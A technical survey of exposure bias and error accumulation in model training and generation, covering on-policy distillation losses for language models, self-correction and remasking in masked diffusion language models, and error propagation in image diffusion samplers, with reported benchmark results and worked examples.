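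Zu and colleagues also changed the loss inside the window. They count how many of each model's 16 most probable next tokens appear on both lists. Where few do, reverse KL, the usual direction for on-policy distillation, trains the student poorly. Its gradient on a token's logit scales with the student's probability for that token, so a token with very low student probability gets almost no correction. If the teacher gives a token 0.3 and the student 0.001, the gradient has a size of about 0.3 under forward KL and 0.006 under reverse KL. When they trained with reverse KL, average overlap at positions that began below 30% rose only from 26.5% to 28.2%.

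The "overlap gate" uses a loss close to forward KL at positions with low overlap and moves gradually towards reverse KL as overlap rises. An extra entry pools the probability of all tokens outside the list, which ordinary versions ignore. Compared with standard on-policy training, average scores over seven mathematics tests rose from 24.9 to 26.8, from 34.7 to 39.5 and from 45.3 to 50.6 for three pairs of models. Most of the gain came from the loss. With the third pair, the new loss applied to full answers did better than the old loss applied to the first 20%.

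A fixed window cuts right and wrong answers alike. Wang, Luo and colleagues keep the whole text if the student's final answer is right and only the beginning if it is wrong. They set the cutoff where the teacher's running average uncertainty on wrong answers begins to exceed that on right ones, which was 100 tokens in their self-distillation experiments. They also use forward KL for right answers and reverse KL for wrong ones, since reverse KL penalizes overconfident tokens more. Average mathematics scores were 2.1 to 2.7 points higher than with plain self-distillation, and the drop in coding scores shrank from 13.9 points to 8.2 in the smallest model and from 8.0 to 1.0 in the largest. Cutting every answer at 100 tokens did worse than their method.

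Wang and colleagues, in *Backtracking When It Strays*, repair the text instead of discarding it:

1. The student reasons step by step, and the program computes the teacher's average probability per token for each step.
2. If the value drops below a threshold, the student has strayed. The threshold is lower where the teacher itself is uncertain, because several routes may be valid there.
3. The program looks back for the step with the sharpest drop, since a false premise often causes visible trouble only some steps later.
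4. The teacher continues from just before that step.
5. The training text joins the student's flawed attempt, a phrase that marks the change of course, and the teacher's correction. The student then trains on it by ordinary fine-tuning.

The student is trained on the kinds of mistakes it makes, while the teacher generates text only from a sound prefix. Scores on reasoning tests rose by about 3% on average. However, the teacher's probability is an imperfect way to detect mistakes. When Yang and colleagues used it to choose between rewritten prompts, it correlated negatively with correct answers (−0.41).

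Liu and colleagues try to keep the teacher useful for longer. At positions where the student is uncertain, their method takes the student's top few candidate tokens and checks how confident the teacher would be one token later. It gives a bonus to candidates that leave the teacher more confident than the others do. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 2.57 points higher on average over six tests, and 4.92 points higher on AIME 2026 with answers of up to 39,000 tokens. But the bonus could favour repetitive text, because language models are very confident about that too.

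### Different optima with the same teacher

If the student can represent its teacher, and nothing else influences training, both losses have the same minimum, the teacher itself. Their minima differ when the student has to compromise. One reason it may have to is its limited size, as Gu and colleagues argued. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, September 2026) analyzes a second reason, learning from several teachers. The result also bears on training with a single teacher, because Di, Li and colleagues treat the student's own starting point as another teacher that holds it back, which they call a simplification.

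With weights w_i that add up to 1, the two best compromises for a whole answer y are

forward KL (off-policy): Σ_i w_i · P_i(y)

reverse KL (on-policy): Π_i P_i(y)^{w_i}, rescaled to add up to 1

One is an arithmetic average and the other a geometric one. Suppose a question has ten possible answers. An expert model with weight 0.9 gives the right answer probability 0.99, and a second model with weight 0.1 gives each answer 0.1. The arithmetic average gives the right answer 0.90 and the geometric average gives it 0.98. If the expert gives the right answer a probability below about 0.76, the arithmetic average is higher. Di and colleagues offer the difference between the two averages as a reason why on-policy training often preserves earlier abilities better than fine-tuning on a teacher's text.

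If the second model is misleading, the arithmetic average still gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89, which is the first model's weight times the probability it gives that answer. The geometric average has no such lower bound. If the second model gives the right answer a probability of 10^−20, a student that matches the geometric average gives it only 0.38. Such small probabilities are less unusual than they look, because a gap of 0.1 per token in log-probability adds up to a factor of 10^20 after 460 tokens.

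Answer length alone can also make the geometric average favour wrong answers that the expert rarely gives. In another example, answers consist of the tokens *a* and *b*, and the right ones start with *a*. The expert starts with *a* 99% of the time. After *a*, it gives nearly all the probability to one choice for each later token, and after *b* it picks each token at random. The second model, again with weight 0.1, picks every token at random. The arithmetic average starts with *a* 94% of the time at any length. The geometric average starts with *a* 98% of the time for answers of one token, 85% for 40 tokens and 11% for 100. Raising probabilities to a power below 1 favours unlikely answers, and at longer lengths a great many unlikely answers start with *b*.

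This reversal happens only with the exact on-policy loss, which takes later tokens into account. Under the usual update, the first token depends only on the two models' probabilities for that token, so a stays at 98% for any length. Ignoring a token's effect on later tokens therefore also protects the student from this failure.

### Reducing drift without student text

*The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* starts from a puzzle in off-policy training. The teacher's full distribution, or soft label, contains more information than a single sampled token, or hard label. Yet a mixture of the two losses beat soft labels alone:

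loss = λ · KL(p ‖ q) − (1 − λ) · log q(a*), with a* sampled from the teacher

The mixture made the student imitate the teacher better on the student's own prefixes but worse on the teacher's. The paper explains this by dividing positions into "bridges" and "gardens". At a bridge, the next token has to be exact, like the sign in a calculation, and an error spoils what follows. At a garden, many tokens would work, such as "great" in place of "excellent". To tell them apart, one can force the teacher to write a particular token at one position, let it continue normally, and measure how much the student's error grows along the resulting text. Large growth indicates a bridge. The idea is similar to the key tokens of Arbuzov and colleagues.

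Running this test for every token in a real vocabulary is infeasible, so practical methods use substitutes. One sets λ to 1 minus the teacher's highest probability, so if the teacher gives its top token a probability of 95%, the hard label gets 95% of the weight. Another uses hard labels early in training and gradually introduces soft ones.

On four reasoning tests, a 3-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter teacher averaged 52.5 with hard labels, 51.9 with soft labels, 53.6 with a fixed mixture and 55.2 with the best variant. The fixed mixture beat on-policy training by 1.43% on average and took roughly a tenth of the time per step. Two of the four tests are multiple-choice, which leaves less room for drift than a long proof.

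The theory is incomplete because the hard and soft losses, averaged over the teacher's samples, differ only by a constant. With unlimited data, the two losses and any mixture of them therefore have the same minimum, so hard labels can reduce drift only through the effects of limited data, limited capacity or the course of training. The paper acknowledges this equivalence and shows that students trained on hard labels become more certain in their predictions. Changing only the temperature did not consistently match the mixture, which suggests that the mixture does more than make students more certain.

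### Choosing a method

Off-policy training is the only option when the teacher is available only as a service that returns text. It also makes sense when many teacher answers already exist, when the student is about as capable as the teacher, or when outputs are short. Mixed labels are worth adding whenever the teacher's probabilities are available, because they add almost no computation. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* found that they also help on student-written text.

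On-policy training is worthwhile when the student is much smaller than the teacher and already gets most problems right. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) adds two conditions. Teacher and student need compatible ways of reasoning, and the teacher must have abilities beyond what the student met in its own training, not just a higher test score. For long answers, the evidence favours starting with a window of a tenth to a quarter of the full length, since the largest loss in Zhang and colleagues' table is 1.5 points.

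If the student mostly fails, its own answers are poor training text. Di and colleagues cite evidence that first fine-tuning the student on the teacher's answers reduces the initial mismatch and makes later on-policy training work better. Alternatively, the teacher can correct the student's answer from its last sound step, as in backtracking. With either method, engineers should track accuracy on held-out problems from both the training subject and other subjects, because the KL to the teacher can fall while both accuracies get worse.

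## Text models that fill in masked tokens

Masked diffusion language models adapt diffusion to text by replacing tokens with a mask symbol, rather than adding Gaussian noise as image models do. The network learns to restore the original tokens and can generate several tokens in one pass. These models also have exposure bias, because the visible tokens around a mask are correct during training but predicted by the model itself during generation.

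A training step takes a correct text, hides a random share of its tokens and runs the network once over the result. The loss counts only the hidden positions:

L = −Σ log p(x_i | visible tokens), summed over the masked positions i

Generation starts from nothing but masks after the prompt:

1. The network gives a probability to every possible token at each masked position.
2. The program takes the most probable token at each position as a candidate.
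3. It commits the candidates with the highest probabilities, either a fixed number of them or all those above a threshold, and leaves the other positions masked.
4. The steps repeat until no masks remain.

Most programs divide the answer into blocks and finish each block before starting the next. *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Frković, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) gives 32 tokens as the standard block length for models in the style of LLaDA, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

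### Tokens that ignore each other and tokens that stay

Suppose half of the training texts complete the sentence "I went to ___ and visited the ___ Tower" with "France" and "Eiffel" and the other half with "Japan" and "Tokyo". A perfect model gives each of these words a probability of 0.5 in its gap. If the program fills both gaps in the same pass, it draws the two words independently from these probabilities, and half the sentences put the Eiffel Tower in Japan or the Tokyo Tower in France. If it fills one gap per pass, the second prediction depends on the first word, and the two words always match.

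More training can't remove this error, because each prediction is already exact. *Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives a formula that separates it from the model's own inaccuracy. Let S be the positions filled in one pass, q the true distribution given the visible tokens and p the model's:

error = Σ_{i in S} KL(q(x_i) ‖ p(x_i)) + KL(q(x_S) ‖ Π_{i in S} q(x_i))

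The sum measures the model's error at each position taken alone. The last term depends only on the data and on which positions the program fills together. In the tower sentence, the sum is zero and the last term is log 2, or about 0.69.

*Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) tested parallel filling on an artificial source of bits whose exact probabilities were available, so model error could not have caused any failures. Each block of bits had to obey a parity rule. Filling a block in one pass broke the rule almost half the time, about as often as random guessing would.

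Filling in only high-probability tokens limits the errors that come from filling several positions at once. If two tokens each have probability 0.99, both are right with probability at least 0.98, however they depend on each other. For 20 tokens at 0.95, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 0. *Limits of Confidence in Diffusion* (2026) explains that the program can't work out which positions are safe to fill together, because it has only one distribution per position. In the tower sentence, those distributions would look the same if the two gaps were independent.

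A wrong token also harms later passes, because the standard procedure never changes a committed token and every later prediction depends on it. Suppose the tower sentence belongs to a story about Paris and the program commits "Japan" in the first gap. The model will then probably write "Tokyo" in the second, even if it fills one gap at a time.

This permanence comes from how the training inputs are made. Masking never replaces a token with a different one, so every visible token in training is correct and the network isn't trained to change any. LLaDA learns to copy visible tokens even though its loss doesn't reward this. In *Revise, Don't Freeze*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined positions where LLaDA's confident choice was wrong. When that wrong token was visible in the text, the network predicted it again 70.1% of the time and the correct token 9.2% of the time.

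### Random errors and plausible errors

LLaDA2.1, a later model in the same family, can overwrite tokens that it has already committed. During its training, a program replaces some visible tokens with random ones from the vocabulary, and the network learns to restore the originals. A model's own mistakes are rarely random, though. Yao (2026), in *Targeted Remasking*, put different words in the first gap of the tower sentence and recorded what the 16-billion-parameter LLaDA2.1-mini predicted for the second:

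| First gap | Prediction for the second gap | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| France | Eiffel | 0.97 |
| A mask | Eiffel | 0.82 |
| Japan | Tokyo | 0.91 |
| banana | Eiffel | 0.33 |

A random word such as "banana" makes the network less certain about the neighbouring words, while a plausible one such as "Japan" makes it confidently predict different ones. "I went to Japan and visited the Tokyo Tower" is a good sentence, so the test shows how strongly a plausible word influences its neighbours rather than how the network handles a mistake. "Japan" becomes a mistake when something else, such as the user's question, calls for a different country. By then the neighbouring words agree with "Japan", so nothing nearby shows that it is wrong. Training on random words gives the network no practice at correcting this kind of mistake.

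Training on random words can also make a network change too many correct tokens. In *DSL-LLaDA*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) continued LLaDA's training for 1,000 steps in several ways, then gave the models real texts with 10% of the tokens replaced at random. The version trained on random words restored 70.8% of the wrong tokens but kept only 82.0% of the correct ones, so in a text of 100 tokens it would fix about 7 errors and introduce about 16. The same amount of extra training on masks alone raised the share of wrong tokens restored from 13.1% to 17.2%. Their own method, which blurs each token with a varying amount of Gaussian noise, restored 64.3% of the wrong tokens and kept 99.0% of the correct ones, but it mostly left plausible factual substitutions uncorrected.

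### Training on the model's own predictions

In February 2026, Schiff, Belhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from Your Mistakes*, proposed training one network both to fill masks and to correct its own output. Their method, ProSeCo, adds a second pass to each training step:

1. Hide random tokens, run the network and compute the usual loss on the masked positions.
2. Take the network's most probable token at every position, which gives a complete text with no masks.
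3. Run the network on that text and add −log p of the correct token at every position.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce both losses.

As in scheduled sampling, the target is still the original text, even where the network filled in an acceptable alternative. This would do no harm if the corrector sampled whole texts from the exact distribution of originals given the draft, because masking the texts again and repeating the process would then leave the true distribution unchanged. The actual corrector picks the most probable token at each position separately, so that guarantee doesn't apply.

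Every few filling steps during generation, the program completes the text with the network's current predictions. It then runs the network on the complete text one or more times and copies the corrected tokens into the positions it had already committed.

Schiff and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA on about 400 billion tokens, mostly mathematics and code. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two sets of short programming tasks (HumanEval and MBPP) and two of mathematics problems:

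| Training and generation | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks only | 58.5 | 56.9 | 88.9 | 46.6 |
| Masks only, twice the training steps | 62.8 | 56.3 | 89.6 | 48.1 |
| Masks and random wrong tokens, with correction | 64.0 | 56.9 | 89.0 | 48.5 |
| ProSeCo, no correction during generation | 69.5 | 57.4 | 91.4 | 52.0 |
| ProSeCo, with correction | 72.6 | 69.3 | 92.2 | 55.1 |

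Since ProSeCo needs two passes per training step, the baseline trained for twice the steps uses roughly the same training compute. Schiff and colleagues compare that baseline with the bottom row, where ProSeCo corrects its text during generation. But correction used 1.6 to 2.9 times as many passes per answer as the masks-only model, and its settings were the best from a sweep on each benchmark, which biases the result in its favor. ProSeCo without correction is the fairer comparison, and it still beats the doubled baseline by 6.7, 1.1, 1.8 and 3.9 points. So the extra loss also helps ordinary generation, perhaps because the network learns to fill in masks when the surrounding text contains errors.

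Correction can also make generation faster. When ProSeCo committed four or eight tokens per step and corrected regularly, it needed 61 to 120 passes per answer instead of 214 to 290 and beat the ordinary masks-only model on all four sets. On HumanEval it scored 61.0, slightly below the doubled baseline. The same correction procedure failed to fix errors when Schiff and colleagues ran it on a model trained only on masks.

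Yu, Zhang and colleagues got a similar effect with far less training: 500 steps, which took about 20 minutes on one GPU. Their method also fills masks with the network's own predictions, but it keeps only the most confident 30% and leaves the rest masked. The training input therefore mixes correct tokens, the network's own tokens and masks, much as a half-finished answer does. After training, the network repeated its wrong tokens 17.0% of the time instead of 70.1%, and produced the correct one 50.2% of the time instead of 9.2%.

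They paired this with a sampler that predicts every position again at each step, including those already filled, and keeps only the most confident predictions. On GSM8K with 64 steps, switching from standard generation to the new sampler lowered the original model's score from 55.3% to 48.0%, since the model often overwrote good tokens, but raised the retrained model's score from 52.8% to 68.3%. On MBPP with 256 steps, however, the original model with standard generation was still ahead, at 39.2% to 36.6%.

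### Remasking without further training

A cheaper idea is to leave the network alone and turn some committed tokens back into masks. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Self-Correction for Multimodal Masked Diffusion Models*, give the rule behind ReMDM, an early method of this kind. Let α_t be the share of tokens that should be visible now and α_s the share after the next step. Each visible token becomes a mask again with probability σ_t, and each masked one receives a token with probability

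[α_s − (1 − σ_t) · α_t] / (1 − α_t)

The sampler fills extra masks to make up for the tokens it remasks. With 50 of 100 tokens visible, a target of 60 and σ_t = 0.1, it remasks about 5 tokens and fills 15 masks.

ReMDM can choose which tokens to mask again at random, or favour those that had a low probability when the model filled them in. Ouyang and colleagues instead use the network's current probability for each token, because the surrounding text has changed since then. In a test of generating images from descriptions, where the model also works with tokens, this raised the score from 0.86 to 0.90, compared with 0.87 for ReMDM. The results on text are weaker. ReMDM's recommended settings lowered all four scores of Schiff and colleagues' masks-only model, and after a search for better settings, only the HumanEval score improved.

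Frković and colleagues compared three newer methods with Fast-dLLM on LLaDA and Dream, another open model. Fast-dLLM commits every token above a threshold and never revises any. One of the newer methods, WINO, adds a masked copy of each position in the current block and prevents the copy from reading the original token. If the network gives that token a probability below 0.8 at the copy, the program remasks the original. Earlier papers had mostly compared remasking with weaker baselines or tested it at a single setting.

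With blocks of 32 tokens, none of the three methods meaningfully beat Fast-dLLM. WINO's best scores were on average 0.4 points higher on LLaDA and 0.5 on Dream, which is small compared with the statistical uncertainty. With blocks of 128, its lead grew to 1.3 and 1.5 points, but it took up to 1.7 times as long as Fast-dLLM. It also still scored lower than Fast-dLLM did with blocks of 32. Most remasked positions received the same token again, probably because the neighbouring tokens already fit the wrong token, so masking it changes little.

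Other groups still use remasking but learn part of the process. In *ReMaRL*, Shibaev, Biktimirov and colleagues (2026) left LLaDA unchanged and trained a small network of about 300,000 parameters to decide which tokens to fill, keep or remask, rewarding it when LLaDA's final answer was correct. The learned policy scored higher than the others they tried, with 4 to 32 passes on mathematics and 8 to 16 on code. In *Random Remasking Scales Masked Diffusion Inference*, Zhou, Wu and Zanette (2026) remasked at random and also trained the model on errors from its own generation. Their method solved over 97% of hard Sudoku puzzles. Sudoku suits this training because each puzzle has only one solution, so the target can't conflict with a valid alternative.

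### Masks instead of overwriting

LLaDA2.1 overwrites a visible token only if another token has a probability above 0.5. Yao pointed out in *Targeted Remasking* that this rule misses obvious errors. In "He felt very purple", LLaDA2.1-mini gives "purple" a probability of 0.00002, "sad" 0.12 and "happy" 0.11. Neither alternative reaches 0.5, so "purple" stays. The rule can also act too soon. In a question whose answer was 857, the model had filled in "8" while the other two digits were still masked. Overwriting changed the "8" to "6", which led to 657. When the program instead masked the "8" until "5" and "7" were filled in, the model predicted "8" again with probability 0.94.

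Yao's method needs no training. After each filling step, it masks visible tokens whose current probability is below 0.3, at most once per position and at most a quarter of the eligible tokens at a time. Later steps refill the masked positions. On 12 benchmarks, the largest change was on CMATH, a set of 1,098 Chinese primary-school math problems, where accuracy rose from 82.3% to 88.3%. Accuracy on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, fell from 64% to 61%, and scores on the other ten changed by about a point or less.

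The CMATH gain came mostly from repairing garbled answers. LLaDA2.1-mini got 194 problems wrong with overwriting, and in 155 of them its reasoning reached the right number but the final answer was corrupted, for example 188 instead of 18. Remasking repaired 92 of these and introduced 30 new cases.

Yao (2026), in *Remask, Don't Replace*, ran the same model on 17 benchmarks, and the results cast doubt on how general this is. On CMATH, overwriting scored 92.26% and remasking 92.35%. Overwriting therefore led to about 85 wrong answers, far fewer than the 155 garbled answers in the other test. At least 70 of those 155 must have come from something in that test's set-up, such as the prompts, software or method of extracting answers.

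Remasking improved 15 of the 17 scores with a higher threshold of 0.7 and up to three remaskings per position. The median gain was 0.5 points, and HumanEval+ rose from 76.8% to 80.5%. In a separate comparison that used the same error-detection rule for both methods, masking a suspect token worked better than overwriting it. But remasking needed 2.0 to 3.1 times as many passes as overwriting, and on 7 of the 17 benchmarks it used more than the one pass per output token that a model writing one token at a time needs.

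The alternative to remasking is to let the model keep overwriting tokens and train it on realistic errors. In *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models*, Yao (2026) had LLaDA2.1-mini fill masks with its own predictions, then trained it to correct the wrong ones and keep the right ones. Only 5% of the filled positions held random words. On CMATH, overwrites per 100 tokens fell from 4.3 to 1.7 and accuracy rose from 82.3% to 87.8%, but answers grew longer and the average number of passes rose from 101 to 255. The baseline is the same low one as in *Targeted Remasking*, so much of this gain may also depend on the test's set-up. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the retrained model scored 84.0%, compared with 82.4% for the original and 81.9% for the original with remasking.

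## How diffusion sampling drifts and how the drift is measured

In image diffusion, later denoising steps can shrink or enlarge the small errors made earlier. This effect can differ greatly between two samplers, even when they use the same network.

### Network error and step-size error

The errors come from two sources. Network error is the gap between the network's noise estimate and the best possible estimate. Step-size error, or discretization error, grows when a sampler takes fewer, longer steps.

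Many clean images could have produced the same noisy image, so the noise estimate with the lowest squared error is the average of the noise over all of them. This average usually differs from the noise actually added, so even a perfect network has a training loss above zero. A high loss at some noise level therefore doesn't mean that the network is bad there.

Both errors change the state, which is the network's next input. *Frequency Regulation for Exposure Bias Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a loop in which a wrong state leads to a wrong noise estimate, which makes the next state worse. For small errors, the loop looks roughly like this:

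error in x̂_{t−1} ≈ M_t · (error in x̂_t) + new network error + new step-size error

M_t is the factor by which one sampling step stretches or shrinks a small difference between two inputs. Earlier errors fade if M_t is below 1, add up if it is close to 1, and grow if it is above 1. Each step uses the previous step's output in all three cases, so this feedback alone doesn't prove that errors accumulate.

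### An example with exact answers

Suppose each data point is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and we use the linear schedule of Ho and colleagues, in which the 1,000 values of β_t add up to about 10.05. A noisy number x_t then has variance ᾱ_t + (1 − ᾱ_t) = 1 at every step, and the best noise estimate is √(1 − ᾱ_t) · x_t.

With this estimate and fresh noise of variance β_t, the stochastic sampler's update becomes

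x̂_{t−1} = √α_t · x̂_t + √β_t · z

The variance after the step is α_t + β_t = 1, so there is no drift. Now suppose the network overstates the noise by 5% at every step. If V_t is the variance of the sampler's state, then

V_{t−1} ≈ (1 − 1.1β_t) · V_t + β_t

The first term removes a share of the variance and the second adds new variance. They balance at V = 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and the variance stays there however long the run continues.

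The deterministic sampler adds nothing back. Each step multiplies the variance by about 1 − 0.05β_t, and over the whole run these factors reduce it to about 0.60. The table gives the final variance for both samplers with 1,000 steps:

| Noise estimate | Stochastic sampler | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% too large | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 5% too small | 1.11 | 1.65 |

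The difference comes from M_t. In the stochastic sampler it is √α_t, so an error at step t is multiplied by √ᾱ_t by the end of the run. The share that survives is less than 1% for an error from step 1,000, 28% for one from step 500, and 95% for one from step 100. Fresh noise replaces the variance that this shrinking removes. In the deterministic sampler M_t is almost exactly 1, so nearly all of an error survives, whichever step it comes from. *Diffusion models for Gaussian distributions* (2024), which solves this kind of case exactly, likewise found that the stochastic sampler is more resilient to errors in the starting noise.

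The example also separates step-size error from network error. Given exact noise estimates, the deterministic sampler's final variance is 0.996 with 1,000 steps, 0.93 with 50 and 0.69 with 10. The stochastic sampler has no step-size error here, but only because the data are Gaussian. For images, adding Gaussian noise at each denoising step is accurate only if the steps are small.

The stochastic sampler's tolerance of old errors therefore comes with worse results on real images. *Elucidating the Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares both samplers on CIFAR-10. With 20 steps, the FID was 8.21 for the deterministic sampler and 20.15 for the stochastic one, and with 100 steps it was 4.06 and 6.73.

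Data with variance 1 are also easy to sample. If the variance were 100, an error made where ᾱ_t is about 0.01 would grow fivefold by the end of the run with the stochastic sampler and sevenfold with the deterministic one. But the data would be ten times as spread out, so the error would still have shrunk relative to their spread.

### A bound that needs accuracy only on true states

The training loss measures the network's error only on real images with added noise. *Sampling is as easy as learning the score* (Chen, Chewi and colleagues, 2022) proved that a low loss on these images can be enough to guarantee good samples. The score of a distribution is the gradient of the logarithm of its probability density, which points towards more probable images. For noisy images, it equals the best noise estimate divided by −√(1 − ᾱ_t), so a network that predicts noise also predicts the score.

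Chen and colleagues assume that the squared error of the network's score, averaged over true noisy images, is at most ε² at every noise level. They assume nothing about the network's accuracy on the sampler's own states. Some earlier proofs required the network to be accurate everywhere, which is unrealistic because training supplies few or no examples in regions where real images are rare.

The proof compares the sampler with an ideal one that knows the exact score:

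1. Both samplers add Gaussian noise of the same size at each step. They differ only in the direction and distance they move before adding it.
2. The KL divergence from the ideal sampler's trajectories to the real sampler's is the sum of the squared differences in those moves, scaled by the amount of fresh noise. The average runs over the ideal sampler's trajectories.
3. The finished image is one part of the trajectory. Two distributions over finished images can't be further apart than the distributions over whole trajectories.

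The second step is the continuous counterpart of the chain rule for KL divergence between whole texts. The result, up to a constant factor, is

TV(samples, data) ≲ √KL(data‖pure noise) · e^(−T) + (L√(dh) + Lmh) · √T + ε√T

Here T is the total noising time, h is the step size, d is the number of pixel values, L measures how sharply the score changes from one image to a nearby one, and m is the typical size of a data point. The first term is the error from starting with pure noise, the second is step-size error, and the third is network error. In these units, T is half the sum of the β_t, or about 5 for the linear schedule.

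The number of steps, T/h, affects only the step-size term. Dividing the same noising process into more steps doesn't raise the bound on network error, because each step moves a shorter distance and adds less error. A thousand network calls therefore need not accumulate more error than a hundred.

For the network that overstates the noise by 5%, ε is 0.05 and the KL divergence between trajectories is about 0.013. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance by 0.08. The actual distance between normal distributions with variances 1 and 0.91 is 0.02, so the bound holds but is loose.

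The deterministic sampler's output has variance 0.60 and is at a distance of 0.12, above the limit of 0.08. The proof doesn't cover this sampler, because without fresh noise the KL divergence between two slightly different trajectories is infinite.

The bound also weakens quickly as images get larger. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 values. If these were independent and each had the same 5% error, the KL divergence between trajectories would be about 39 and the bound would be useless. The true total variation would also be close to 1, although a viewer might notice only slightly reduced contrast.

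*An Overview of Diffusion Models* (2024) lists several other results of this kind, all of which assume an accurate score. *From Score Matching to Diffusion* (2025) traces how errors from training a linear score on Gaussian data affect the final samples. *Diffusion models for Gaussian distributions* compares the error sources using a trained network of standard design and concludes that network error may be the most important.

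### The case for amplification

Li and van der Schaar (2024), in *On Error Propagation of Diffusion Models*, disagree with much of this. They begin with a fair criticism of earlier work, which inferred that errors accumulate simply because diffusion models work in a chain. Errors don't accumulate in some chain-like models, so the claim needs proof.

They define two errors. With p for the model's distribution and q for the true one,

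modular error at step t = E[KL(p(x_{t−1}|x_t) ‖ q(x_{t−1}|x_t))], with x_t from the model's own run

cumulative error at step t = KL(p(x_{t−1}) ‖ q(x_{t−1}))

The modular error belongs to a single denoising step, and the cumulative error includes everything that went wrong up to then. Li and van der Schaar connect them by an amplification factor μ_t:

cumulative error at t = modular error at t + μ_t · (cumulative error at t + 1)

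Their theorem states that μ_t is at least 1, so every step passes on all the earlier error or enlarges it. This can't be right in general. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between the two distributions over pairs (x_t, x_{t−1}) equals the modular error plus the earlier cumulative error. Dropping x_t from the pair can't increase the divergence, so the cumulative error after the step is at most this sum. The theorem can hold only when it equals the sum.

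Li and van der Schaar mistakenly assume that the network's output has the same distribution as the added noise, with variance 1, whatever its input. The best estimate averages over many possible noises, so its variance is smaller than the noise's. In the example it is 1 − ᾱ_t, or 0.10 at step 100. They also offer a weaker assumption, that the output has variance at least 1, but their justification requires the prediction error to go to zero, which no network can achieve.

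For the stochastic sampler that overstates the noise by 5%, the modular errors add up to about 0.011 over the run. The cumulative error at the end is 0.002, so about four-fifths of the error has disappeared.

Li and van der Schaar also measured the drift in trained models. They compared 1,000 states from the sampler with 1,000 real images at the same noise level, using a kernel distance, which measures how far apart two sets of points are. On both CIFAR-10 and small ImageNet images, the distance rose rapidly towards the end of sampling. This is good evidence that the sampler's states differ from true ones, but weaker evidence of amplification. Both sets are almost pure noise at the start and can't be told apart, so any network error, amplified or not, would make the distance rise as the noise clears. They also claim that the kernel distance is an upper bound on the KL divergence, but their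 own proof shows that the distance is always below 4, while KL divergence has no upper limit.

They reply to Chen and colleagues that a theorem that assumes small score errors is unsuited to studying propagation. They believe real networks are inaccurate near the end of sampling, and they accept that propagation would hardly matter if every step were accurate. The dispute is therefore partly about how large the network's errors are, which only measurements can settle.

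### Starting from a real image

In *Input Perturbation Reduces Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models*, Ning and colleagues designed a test that varies the length of the run:

1. Take a real image and add the noise of step t with the closed formula.
2. Run the ordinary stochastic sampler from there for the remaining t steps.
3. Do this for 50,000 images and compute the FID of the results.

They used ADM, a diffusion model by Dhariwal and Nichol, on ImageNet pictures of 32 by 32 pixels:

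| Denoising steps | 100 | 300 | 500 | 700 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 0.983 | 1.808 | 2.587 | 3.105 | 3.544 |

An exact sampler would turn true noisy images back into correctly distributed clean ones from any starting point, so its FID would stay almost flat. The rise is therefore evidence of error, though error doesn't cause all of it. After 100 steps of noise an image is nearly intact, so the output is close to a copy of a training picture, which lowers FID.

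Each additional hundred steps raises the FID by about 0.4 between 100 and 500 steps, but by only 0.15 between 700 and 1,000, so the figures don't show errors compounding. The extra steps are the early ones, where noise still dominates. Either the network makes smaller errors there or the later steps remove much of the error.

Ning and colleagues also took the fact that ADM often did better with fewer steps as evidence that errors accumulate. With 300 steps instead of 1,000, FID improved on four of five datasets, but only by 0.02 to 0.10, and on the fifth, celebrity faces, it worsened by 0.22. The paper reports both 3.60 and 3.53 as ADM's score on small ImageNet images with 1,000 steps, so most of these gains are about as large as the variation between measurements of the same model. With 100 steps, ADM did worse than with 1,000 on all five datasets.

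In an appendix, they repeated the test without fresh noise and measured the average distance per pixel value between the result and the original image. This distance, which can be at most 2, rose from 0.05 after 100 steps to 0.82 after 1,000. The increase is little evidence of drift, because heavy noise destroys the information any sampler would need to recover the original image. In the Gaussian example, the same procedure with an exact network gives a distance of 0.26 after 100 steps and 0.80 after 1,000.

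### Longer noise predictions during sampling

A network's outputs can also reveal that its inputs have changed. In *Elucidating the Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models*, Ning and colleagues compared the average length of the noise prediction (the square root of its summed squares) when the network received real CIFAR-10 images with noise added and when it received the states of a 20-step sampling run. They used 50,000 samples at each step. The inputs are the same at the start, but at every later step the predictions were longer during sampling.

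This comparison avoids the flaw of the pixel test because it uses averages over two whole sets, which would agree if the network were exact and the steps were small enough. But the run had only 20 steps, so step-size error contributes to the gap.

A comparison of two deterministic samplers suggests how much. Euler's method uses one network call per step. Heun's method takes a trial step, calls the network again at the new point, and then repeats the step with the average of the two directions. Ning and colleagues ran both on EDM, a diffusion model by Karras and colleagues, and found a smaller gap in prediction length with Heun's method. The table gives the FID on CIFAR-10 for the same number of network calls, which means about half as many steps for Heun's method:

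| Network calls | Euler | Heun |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 12.28 | 7.16 |
| 21 | 6.29 | 2.33 |
| 35 | 3.81 | 1.97 |

Both methods use the same trained network, so the improvement from 3.81 to 1.97 did not require better noise estimates on real images. Ning and colleagues say that Heun's method, besides having a smaller step-size error, pulls the trajectory back to where the network is reliable. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because a smaller step-size error also keeps the states closer to those seen in training.

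In *Elucidating the SNR-t Bias of Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison of lengths with 2,000 samples from ADM. The predictions were again longer during sampling, and the result was the same for three further random seeds and for batches of 10, 100 and 1,000 samples.

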